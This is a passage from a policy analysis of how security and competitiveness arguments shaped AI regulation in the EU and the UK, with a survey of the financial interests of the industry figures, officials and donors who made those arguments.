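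Article 2(3) excludes AI systems only if they are used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Act still applies to the civilian uses of dual-use products. A company that sells the same image-recognition system to an army and a railway operator must meet the Act's requirements for the civilian sale. If police adopt a military system for ordinary law enforcement, they must ensure that it complies. The army can keep using the system whether or not it complies. General-purpose models are harder to separate into civilian and military uses because the exclusion covers AI systems, not models. A developer that sells a model to the public has duties for it even if a defence ministry is also a customer.

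The Act therefore cannot stop a European army from using AI that fails a civilian requirement. It can still affect defence indirectly, by raising costs for companies that sell to both civilian and military customers or by delaying a civilian model that an army also wants. Anyone who says the Act weakens European defence has to show that these indirect effects are large.

### American pressure and the code of practice

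On 11 February 2025 Vice President JD Vance made the American argument at an AI summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead of AI safety, as Nover (2025) reported in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*. He warned about excessive regulation and authoritarian regimes, and criticised the EU's laws on privacy and online content. He also made a complaint about trade, saying that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

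Vance's security claim was about which supplier Europeans should choose. He warned that authoritarian states subsidise and export cheap technology, and that a country which relies on it is chaining itself to a master. He wanted Europeans to build on American technology instead. An editorial by VOA, the US government's broadcaster, quotes him as saying that the United States was the leader in AI and planned "to keep it that way". For Europeans worried about dependence, his proposal would reduce their reliance on China but increase their reliance on the United States.

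The speech pleased American opponents of regulation. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* called it a "full-throated rejection" of the European approach. *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) described a widening division between the United States, Europe and China. The United States and Britain did not sign the summit's statement.

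The same week, the Commission dropped a proposed law on liability for harm from AI. The timing looked like a concession to Vance, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology sovereignty and security, told the *Financial Times* that the reason was competitiveness, not American pressure. Her explanation is plausible, because Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had criticised the burden of EU technology rules in a report for the Commission before Trump was elected.

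American officials kept up the pressure. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU objected to a draft code of practice for general-purpose models. In August Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. In December his trade representative threatened restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral as a possible target. Abiri sees pressure on allies as one way the deregulatory thinking he criticises spreads. The threat to limit chip exports is also good evidence that European fears of dependence are justified. It can be used to argue for relaxing the rules so that European companies grow faster, or for keeping them so as not to reward the threat.

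The code of practice came out on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers may sign it as a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act. A week earlier, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, had asked the Commission to delay the Act's main duties for two years. They said that unclear and overlapping rules endangered European champions and kept other industries from using AI at the scale needed to compete globally.

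Mistral signed the code anyway, as did Aleph Alpha, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Google warned that the Act and the code could slow Europe's development and use of AI. Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty, went beyond the Act and would hold back European companies that build on frontier models. These objections were mostly about growth, and the European companies Meta described would often have been building on American models. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. The Act binds Chinese developers that sell in the EU whether or not they sign, although the Commission may struggle to enforce it against a company with no European office.

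### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay and simplify parts of the Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament adopted the final version on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The new law took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

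| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child abuse images | None | December 2026 |
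| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

In a memorandum accompanying its proposal, the European Commission said it wanted to strengthen competitiveness and reduce burdens on business. It also said that technical standards for high-risk AI were missing and that member states were late in choosing the authorities to enforce the rules. The memorandum's statement of reasons and objectives does not mention defence, foreign rivals or dependence on their technology.

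The missing standards were a real problem. The Act sets general requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, and standards turn them into tests manufacturers can carry out. Virkkunen said in November that the standards had to be ready a year before the next phase of the Act and were not, as Euronews (2025) reported. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association, complained of "artificial time pressure" in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026). This reason for delay would hold even if no other country had an AI industry, but it doesn't justify weakening the requirements once the standards are ready.

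The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the same reasons. Its preamble justifies the new dates on the grounds that standards and authorities were not ready on time. It also cites "competitiveness and innovation" in promising help to companies that must follow several laws at once. Member states had mostly asked for predictability. In February 2026 comments collected in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Ireland wanted fixed dates for legal certainty, Finland wanted companies to have enough notice, and Denmark wanted official guidance at least six months before the rules applied. Estonia asked the drafters to specify the "implementation challenges".

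Politicians mentioned sovereignty more in speeches. In the autumn of 2025, Virkkunen argued for simpler rules and European champions in AI and defence, according to Forum Europa's *Virkkunen Advocates Simplifying EU Regulations and Promoting "Technological Champions"*. The day before the proposal appeared, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a Berlin summit on digital sovereignty that he hoped for a "big bold step", as quoted in Euronews' *France, Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (2025). Marilena Raouna, a minister from Cyprus, which chaired the Council in early 2026, made the strongest claim. She called streamlining the AI rules "essential for ensuring the EU's digital sovereignty" in the Council of the EU's *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence*.

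When governments gave their final approval in June, Raouna spoke of competitiveness, legal certainty and growth, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The public arguments for the delay were much more about competitiveness and late standards than about security and sovereignty. Ministers may have cared more about dependence than they wrote down, but they could justify the delay without it.

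The Omnibus was also a weak tool for reducing dependence, because it helps foreign suppliers as much as European ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which lobbied for large technology companies in the American antitrust fight, welcomed the delay and asked for bolder changes, Euronews reported. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, called the proposal a step forward. But it warned that simplification alone "will not reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technologies" and asked for public buyers to favour European products. Niestadt (2026) quotes the warning in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of Parliament. Some conservatives who supported lighter rules agreed. The Conservative's *EU Has Postponed the AI Act* called for investment in European models, semiconductors, cloud services and supercomputers.

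*European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (Armangau, 2025) reports that members of Parliament and outside experts regretted the retreat from rules the EU had adopted only a year earlier. One critic warned that a biased model could deny someone a loan without the person's knowledge. Consumer groups objected to the delay. They and the EU's data protection authorities also opposed a plan to stop registering systems that providers had judged not to be high-risk, since a provider could then exempt itself without the public knowing. Niestadt adds that the Commission carried out no separate impact assessment, saying the changes were "technical in nature". That description is hard to accept, because the changes delay rules on hiring, policing and credit by 16 months.

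The critics won some changes. Parliament and the Council restored registration in a simpler form and added the ban on sexual images. But the critics did not stop the delay, which Parliament's two lead committees approved in March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. Reuters reported in *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) that when negotiators reached a deal in May, critics said Europe was caving in to large technology companies.

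That month, Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* suggested that Europe had softened its rules partly for another reason, to gain access to the most advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos. If so, dependence on American AI was already shaping European law. But the article offers no evidence that any legislator voted for that reason, and the high-risk rules were a poor concession to offer for access to Mythos, because they mainly concern particular uses and products.

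The Omnibus left in place the duties on general-purpose models, which are the ones that matter most to Anthropic and its rivals. The Computer & Communications Industry Association had asked for a higher computing threshold for systemic risk, but legislators did not adopt one. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine developers who break these duties, on the schedule the EU had set two years earlier.

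## How has the argument been used in the United Kingdom?

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from AI. Sunak also set up the AI Safety Institute to test frontier models, and the leading developers voluntarily agreed to this. He did not want a law yet because he thought governments could not write sensible rules for something they did not understand, not because of national security.

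In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour pledged binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. But in that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, ministers promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" and listed no AI bill. Joe Biden was still US president, so a wish to please Donald Trump is unlikely to explain this first hesitation.

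### The refusal in Paris

On 11 February 2025 Britain and the United States declined to sign the statement from the Paris AI summit, where Vance had attacked excessive regulation. Downing Street said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). A spokesman denied that Britain was following Washington.

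Downing Street complained that the statement, which contained no binding rules, paid too little attention to security. Taken at face value, this was almost the reverse of the security argument against regulation. The Law Gazette observed that Britain and the United States had refused to sign "apparently for contrary reasons".

Britain's stated reason is hard to test without knowing what wording ministers wanted. Lord Vallance, the science minister, repeated it in a written answer two weeks later, and Twycross (2025), another minister, used nearly the same words in a letter that July. Feryal Clark, a junior technology minister, told Parliament that Britain agreed with much of the statement and had signed other agreements at the summit, including one on cybersecurity. In April the Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Kramer asked which words the government had wanted removed, and Vallance offered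 to send her the details in writing, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025).

### A new name for the institute

Three days after the refusal, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the new name matched what most people would expect such a body to do. He stressed that its scientists were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination".

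The table shows what changed, according to three sources: the speech, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, and a letter from Kyle (2025) to Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science committee.

| Subject | After the renaming |
|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Stayed, with help from the defence ministry's science laboratory |
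| Cyberattacks | Stayed, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre |
| Loss of human control over AI | Stayed |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse images | Gained a new criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office |
| Bias and freedom of speech | Left to other programmes in Kyle's department |

Ministers presented the renaming both as a new focus and as a continuation of existing work. Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and told the Commons that the name reflected priorities its team had "always focused on" (Kyle, 2025). This overstated the continuity, because the institute's first published plan, in November 2023, had listed AI's effects on society as a subject for testing, alongside dangerous abilities and loss of control.

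The institute has kept working to prevent catastrophes, as well as hacking and fraud, since "security" replaced "safety" in its name. Its work still covers the danger of losing control of advanced AI, which Kyle said in Munich "would be catastrophic". In November 2026 the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. They warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that AI's abilities might exceed people's capacity to control them. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to Self (2026), in *Burnham*.

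The reading is more accurate if safety includes protection from unfair treatment. The programmes Kyle named in his letter to Onwurah were meant to develop remedies for bias and help organisations adopt AI responsibly. Neither aim requires anyone to test frontier models for discrimination before release, which the institute has the staff and access to do.

The other reading is that security language protected the institute's work and budget. The institute has since survived a change of prime minister and is now part of the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. It has more than 100 technical specialists, and its description of its work lists over £15 million in research grants. In October 2026 it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and it has since found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours.

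But the institute might have grown just as much under its old name, because the dangers it studies grew too, and no minister said that the new name was meant to protect it. The best support for the view that it did comes from the United States, where the Trump administration also dropped "safety" from its own institute's name but kept the institute. The word had evidently become a liability in Washington, and a British body that depends on American companies for access to their models had good reason to drop it. This better explains how the new name might have protected the institute's work than how it might have protected its budget.

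Kyle also told his Munich audience that the institute's testing was "not a barrier to market access". As he described it, the institute could warn about a model but not keep it off the market. Labour's promised bill would have strengthened the institute's position.

### The delayed AI bill

The bill would have required companies to submit their models to the institute for testing. Ministers were expected to introduce it before Christmas 2024, but early in 2025 they delayed it until at least the summer. They feared a backlash from the Trump administration, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* adds that they did not want to discourage investment, especially by American companies.

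These accounts seem to rely on very few sources. City AM cites three Labour sources, and TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* refers to anonymous Labour sources who spoke to *The Guardian*.

In June 2025 Kyle postponed the bill for at least another year so that it could also cover copyright, Tech Monitor reported. In July Twycross wrote of the government's "ambition to bring forward AI legislation", but said that any law must fit "a broader global approach to AI security". Parliament began a new session in 2026, but the government still did not introduce the bill. That September a spokesperson said that nobody should assume existing law would always be sufficient, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). Weeks later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026)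 reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

Fear of Washington is consistent with the first delay but cannot fully explain it. The same government has been willing to anger American technology companies over other matters. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan took pride in announcing a social media ban for under-16s and in standing up to "the richest man in the world". If ministers were more cautious about AI, it may be because Britain can do without a social media app more easily than frontier models.

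Growth policy explains the timing about as well. In January 2025 the government published an AI Opportunities Action Plan by the entrepreneur Matt Clifford, which set out to make Britain an "AI Superpower" by 2030, according to Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate*. This economic motive is hard to separate from the wish to please Washington, because much of the investment ministers wanted was American.

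The copyright dispute best explains the second delay. Musicians, authors and many members of the House of Lords opposed a plan to let AI companies train models on protected work unless its owners objected. Once ministers had put safety and copyright into one bill, a fairly simple testing duty had to wait for a settlement between the technology and creative industries. Pinsent Masons' *The UK AI policy pivot signalled by new copyright reports* (2026) argues that by March 2026 the government seemed less interested in having companies train models in Britain than in getting people to use models trained abroad.

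Narayan later argued against an AI bill on the grounds that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that this was an overstatement, since a developer who trains on unlicensed work mainly risks a civil lawsuit from the owners. The law may also not apply to models trained abroad. The picture agency Getty dropped part of its case against Stability AI because it had no evidence that the company had trained its model in Britain. If copyright law does not cover foreign training, it cannot protect Britons from the main danger, a harmful model built in, say, California.

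A shortage of parliamentary time is the weakest explanation. Labour had a large majority and found time for a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as energy and water. Ministers may also use that bill to regulate AI. Narayan (2026) said in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that ministers were considering how it could cover the risk of losing control of AI and the reporting of near misses. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government had tabled a clause giving it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes the clause as Smith describes it, ministers will gain much of the power the original bill was meant to create.

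### Fear of losing access

On 18 November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, published *Guardrails for growth*. It found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI and identified ten gaps. For example, the government has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release, and no system of compulsory incident reporting. The AI Security Institute relies on the goodwill of companies, which do not have to show it new models or act on its findings.

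Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", and he called for international agreement that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said testing before release should become the norm.

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. He told the BBC that by passing such a law Britain might find it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also said that no country could pass such a law alone, and that it was "not as easy" as legislating the risks away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Officials reportedly feared that the institute could lose its early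 access to American models if a new regulator were created.

Reynolds was making a security argument. He accepts that Britain depends on foreign models and fears that a rule would cut off the supply, whereas the European worry is that rules will increase this dependence. He mentioned the rivalry between China and the United States as something Britain has to live with, and was not defending a British lead over China.

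The fear has some basis. Narayan said in October that the government had spent weeks working with AI companies and the US government "to retain access" for the institute to unreleased models, which suggests ministers could not be sure of that access. Losing commercial models would also do harm. In two pilot programmes, officials used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 government departments. Burnham said Britain had suffered more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Companies sometimes withhold products because of regulation, as Meta did in the EU in 2024 with some of its Llama models.

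The EU also provides the best evidence against Reynolds's argument, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stayed in its market despite the AI Act's testing duties. Britain is a smaller market, so a company would lose less by leaving, but the leading developers already allow the kind of testing it would be leaving to avoid.

The argument also conflates the public's access to models on sale with the institute's access to models before release. If Parliament made testing a condition of sale, the institute would have a right to see every model a company wanted to sell in Britain. It would lose early access only if the company gave up the British market or the US government forbade the company to share the model. Companies might be less frank with officials who could punish them, though Parliament could reduce that problem by keeping the institute's researchers separate from the regulator.

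Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right about commercial products, but a British law could do little about an open-weight model that people download from abroad. Narayan made this point in his October speech, saying that openly distributed models make it impossible to be "an isolated island".

In the same speech, Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Britain created its first factory inspectors because earlier child labour laws had achieved little with no one able to enforce them. He used the example to show that a state needs expertise as well as laws. But Parliament also gave those inspectors the right to enter the mills, and the institute has no such right over AI companies.

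Burnham hopes to agree an AI compact with the G20 countries while Britain holds the group's presidency in 2027, though he admits that the world cannot wait for the leaders' summit that November. Ministers may have less to fear from Washington than they reportedly did in early 2025. The Trump administration now demands incident reports and outside audits itself, so it would find it harder to object in principle to a British testing law.

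## Who makes the argument, and what interests do they disclose?

Jonathan Reynolds made the security argument as a government minister. In the United States, much of the talk of a race with China has come from people who build AI, sell chips for it or own shares in AI companies. *When the chips are down*, a 2026 study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Hashim and Snell, traces the technology industry's use of the idea. According to an article in Transformer based on their work, companies have used the race to argue for export controls and military partnerships as well as for lighter regulation.

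Some of those aims conflict. Anthropic wants tighter export controls and the chip maker Nvidia has called them "misguided", but both say their policies would help the United States win the race. So no single commercial interest can explain the race argument's popularity. Samm Sacks, who studies China at the think tank New America, offered a simpler explanation, telling Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

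*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses linked unrestricted AI development with American values and with rivalry between countries, and that several senators then made the same link. This is consistent with the view that politicians learned the argument from the industry, but senators had been hearing about Chinese AI since 2017, and some may already have accepted the argument.

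### Developers and their investors

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) makes money when the AI companies it part-owns grow. During the fight over SB 1047, it paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, to warn Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. The firm also signed its own letters against the bill, so legislators knew who had sent them, but they could not tell how much the firm stood to lose because venture capital firms do not have to publish the size of their stakes in private companies.

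In August 2025 a16z and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed a new super PAC network called Leading the Future. In its founding statement, the network promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority" or make AI's benefits harder to deliver (Fortune, 2025). *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports, based on Federal Election Commission filings, that the network has since received $125 million from Brockman, his wife Anna, a16z and its founders. Brockman gave his share personally, so it does not appear as a gift from OpenAI.

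Voters heard little of this reasoning. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the ads often did not mention AI. Leading the Future sent $20 million each to a super PAC aimed at Democrats and one aimed at Republicans. The first praised a candidate in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", and the second promoted Chris Gober, a candidate in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that another ad for Gober praised his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China", without mentioning AI. The paper also names Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence software company Palantir, among the network's backers.

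Meta has paid for the argument through an advocacy group, the American Edge Project. Responsible Statecraft put Meta's contribution at more than $85 million by 2024, and said the group had run ads calling AI regulation "pro-China legislation". The group's name does not reveal its funder, so a viewer could easily take its ads for the work of people concerned only with national defence. By 2026 the group was defending data centres too. Its chief executive wrote that China could not build as much as the United States, so it was trying to persuade Americans to hold themselves back. Experts told Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, that the idea of China meaningfully driving US opposition to data centres was far-fetched.

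Capelouto also cites a *WIRED* report that a group backed by technology figures had paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat. Payment does not make the message false, but viewers who see the same warning from several apparently unconnected people will tend to assume that each reached it independently, when one sponsor may have paid them all to repeat it.

### Chip makers, defence contractors and a fund manager

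Nvidia would lose sales if developers trained fewer large models, and it loses sales when the US government restricts exports. The company's opposition to export controls and Jensen Huang's dismissal of the September 2026 warnings both suit its financial interests. Nvidia is a listed company and must publish its revenue, so its interest is easier to measure than a16z's.

Defence contractors have mostly used the AI race with China to ask for government business. In January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which supplies data and software for AI, ran a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang had earlier told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Transformer reports that Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022 and that Palantir, whose chief executive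 makes similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Both companies gain from a larger military budget for AI. They less clearly gain from the defeat of civilian safety rules, so their contracts are weaker evidence of a motive to oppose those rules.

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in 2024, calling for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Transformer put the fund at over $1.5 billion. His investments suggest that he believed his own forecast, since he and his clients lose money if it is wrong, but they also give him a financial reason to keep making it.

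### Advisers and officials

Eric Schmidt's case shows that an adviser can have a large interest without breaking a rule. CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the National Security Commission on AI. CNBC found no sign that he had broken the law, and Congress had designed the Commission to include people from industry. Anthropic announced one of the investments in May 2021, when it named Schmidt among the backers of its $124 million funding round. That was almost three months after the Commission's final report and about four months before the Commission closed.

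Schmidt's other interests are sometimes confused with these. According to Responsible Statecraft, he founded White Stork, a company developing AI attack drones for Ukraine, in August 2023. The Commission had closed nearly two years earlier, so the company could not have been a conflict of interest during his time as chair. The same article says he funds the Special Competitive Studies Project, the Commission's private successor, so it cannot independently support his views.

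David Sacks, who makes the race argument, has faced questions about his investments. According to a White House memo posted in June 2025, he was selling his holdings in companies such as Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (Axios, 2025). But he and his firm, Craft Ventures, kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). *The New York Times* counted at least 449, and Public Citizen's *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve* cited that figure in calling for him to resign.

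A federal criminal statute bars officials from working on matters that would affect their own finances unless the government gives them a waiver. The White House gave Sacks waivers for AI and cryptocurrency. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis. Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold positions worth hundreds of millions of dollars at a substantial cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. His sales don't answer Clark's objection, which concerned what he still owned, though he may well have lost money by taking the job.

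The waivers can also make a large holding look small. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee quotes the White House saying that his stakes in private cryptocurrency companies were less than 3.8% of his investment assets. For someone with a billion dollars invested, 3.8% is $38 million.

An "FDA for AI" would mainly burden the companies that train frontier models, and Sacks had given up his shares in two of them. The effect on his remaining holdings would be less direct. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) lists Replit, which makes an AI coding tool, and the weapons maker Anduril among Craft's investments. Start-ups that build products on other companies' models could suffer if an agency delayed those models, but they could also gain if testing made customers trust the products more. So Sacks has an interest in AI regulation, but it is hard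 to say how much any particular rule would cost him.

Sacks left his White House post in March 2026 and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against industry influence in government, says that 12 of the council's 13 members are executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments. When Sacks made the race argument on television that June, Fox Business described him as a "longtime Silicon Valley entrepreneur" and did not mention his portfolio.

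Other Trump appointees have similar connections. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was a partner at a16z, and Michael Kratsios, another senior appointee, was a managing director at Scale AI. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, gave $15 million to support JD Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. These connections help explain whom the administration listens to, but it still demanded incident reports and outside audits in the autumn of 2026.

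Democrats who opposed SB 1047 had ties to the industry too. Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* reports that Zoe Lofgren had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from large technology companies and venture capital, and that her daughter works on Google's legal team. Lofgren represents much of Silicon Valley, so she would have heard the industry's objections without any donations. Her main argument was that the science of AI testing was immature, which scientists could assess for themselves.

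The interests of the twelve former security officials who wrote against the antitrust bills in 2021 are harder to judge. Readers would have assumed that retired intelligence and defence leaders were disinterested, so the industry ties that *Politico* uncovered were worth knowing. But the AI Now Institute says only that the ties were to organisations "linked to or funded by" large technology companies, which could mean anything from a salary to an unpaid board seat. Dismissing the letter on that basis would also require dismissing a good deal of research on the other side.

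### The money behind safety rules

Transformer's primary funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that works on global catastrophic risks and is backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation also supports the Tarbell Center, whose resident journalist wrote Transformer's article on the race narrative. Hashim, who worked with that journalist on the 2026 study, edits Transformer. People whose work depends on a donor worried about AI therefore helped produce a leading account of how money spread the race narrative. The article discloses these facts in a parenthesis about halfway through.

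The same foundation has funded RAND, the defence research organisation, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which began in 2019 with a $55 million grant from the foundation. It also backs the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in federal agencies, think tanks and congressional offices. According to Transformer, this network helped persuade the Biden administration that China must not reach AGI first, and several people who had worked at CSET or in the White House science office shaped the 2022 export controls. Moskovitz's money has therefore supported critics of the race narrative as well as people who acted on it.

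That makes it hard to accuse Open Philanthropy of simply paying for one conclusion, but its grantees still have interests of their own. People who study catastrophic risk from AI for a living could lose their careers if the risk proves small, much as investors could lose money under strict regulation. Some of the interests are also financial. Open Philanthropy once made a $30 million grant to OpenAI, a founder and former chief executive of the foundation joined Anthropic's staff in 2025, and Moskovitz and Schmidt both took part in the same 2021 funding round for Anthropic.

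Anthropic is the largest known corporate donor on the side of regulation. It has given $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that calls for AI safety rules and opposes Leading the Future. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the group's super PAC network. The network's ads are no more candid than its rival's. Koltai found that they praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience, and none of her examples mention AI.

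The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, Sledge reports. They spent $21.3 million of that on one candidate, Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. One network attacked him and the other defended him, and he lost. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in political gifts from AI companies, executives and investors before the midterms and describes them as an effort to buy influence for the industry. The total shows how much AI money has entered politics, but it combines gifts from people who disagree about safety rules.

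Sacks thinks Anthropic would profit from the rules it supports. A $2 million audit is a small expense for a company worth nearly a trillion dollars, but it might ruin a start-up. Anthropic also stands to gain from export controls, which deny chips to Chinese developers that sell cheaper models. Anthropic and Nvidia hold opposite views on chips and national security, and each company's view matches its commercial interest.

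On safety rules, the record in California gives less support to Sacks's theory. SB 1047's $100 million threshold would have exempted most start-ups. The AI safety researcher Michael Cohen, quoted by Obsolete, said that Anthropic had asked legislators for weaker whistleblower protections, an end to customer checks by computing providers, and optional audits. A company that hoped to burden its rivals would have had reason to keep the audits compulsory. Obsolete adds that a licensing system might help established firms but that no firm wants more liability. Anthropic's requests are more consistent with wanting some regulation while limiting its own costs.

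### What disclosure laws leave out

Most of these interests are public because journalists looked for them or because the donors announced them. The law requires much less.

| System | What it reveals | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| US lobbying law | Clients, bills, and total spending each quarter | The arguments used, the officials contacted, and most advertising |
| US election law | Donors to super PACs, and the PACs' payments | The people behind a non-profit or company that donates |
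| US federal ethics rules | The investments of senior officials, in broad ranges of value | The investments of many temporary advisers |
| EU Transparency Register | Lobbying budgets, the laws concerned, and meetings with senior EU officials | Most lobbying of national governments |
| UK register of consultant lobbyists | The clients of hired lobbyists | Lobbying by a company's own staff, and all spending |

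Under the American Lobbying Disclosure Act, people generally count as lobbyists only if they contact officials more than once for a client and spend at least a fifth of their working time for that client on lobbying. A chief executive who occasionally phones the president does not meet this test, so calls like those of May 2026 need not appear in any report. Companies also do not have to divide their spending by subject. Obsolete repeats an estimate that AI lobbying in the United States cost about $94 million in the first three months of 2023, but a figure drawn from such reports will include whatever else those companies lobbied about.

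Super PACs have to name their donors, which is how Koltai could trace Leading the Future's $125 million, but non-profits organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code do not. One of these non-profits, Public First Action, has passed $24.3 million to three super PACs. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending its donation on elections. Nobody outside the group can check that from public filings, and the condition may make little difference in practice, because a group with $20 million from Anthropic and $20 million from other donors could spend the first sum on general campaigning and the second on elections.

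The super PAC Leading the Future has a non-profit of its own, Build American AI, which began as an offshoot to run ads for federal rather than state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). By August 2026 it had about $50 million and was preparing to campaign for data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin (Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026)). Neither side is more open than the other about this kind of funding, though Anthropic did announce its gifts.

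Payments can be as hard to follow as donations. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising Sledge's investigation, says the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A campaign finance watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. If a super PAC reports only that it paid a new company, the public may never learn who made an ad or how much each broadcaster received. Videos about China that mention no candidate usually fall outside election reporting.

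Permanent senior federal officials must publish their investments. Sacks was a "special government employee", a temporary status for people who work no more than 130 days in a year, and many such employees file their disclosures confidentially. In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren and other members of Congress asked him how many days he had worked, in a letter her office published. The public knew about his holdings largely because the waivers described them. The public may learn less about an official who needs no waiver, and members of Congress do not have to report where their adult children work.

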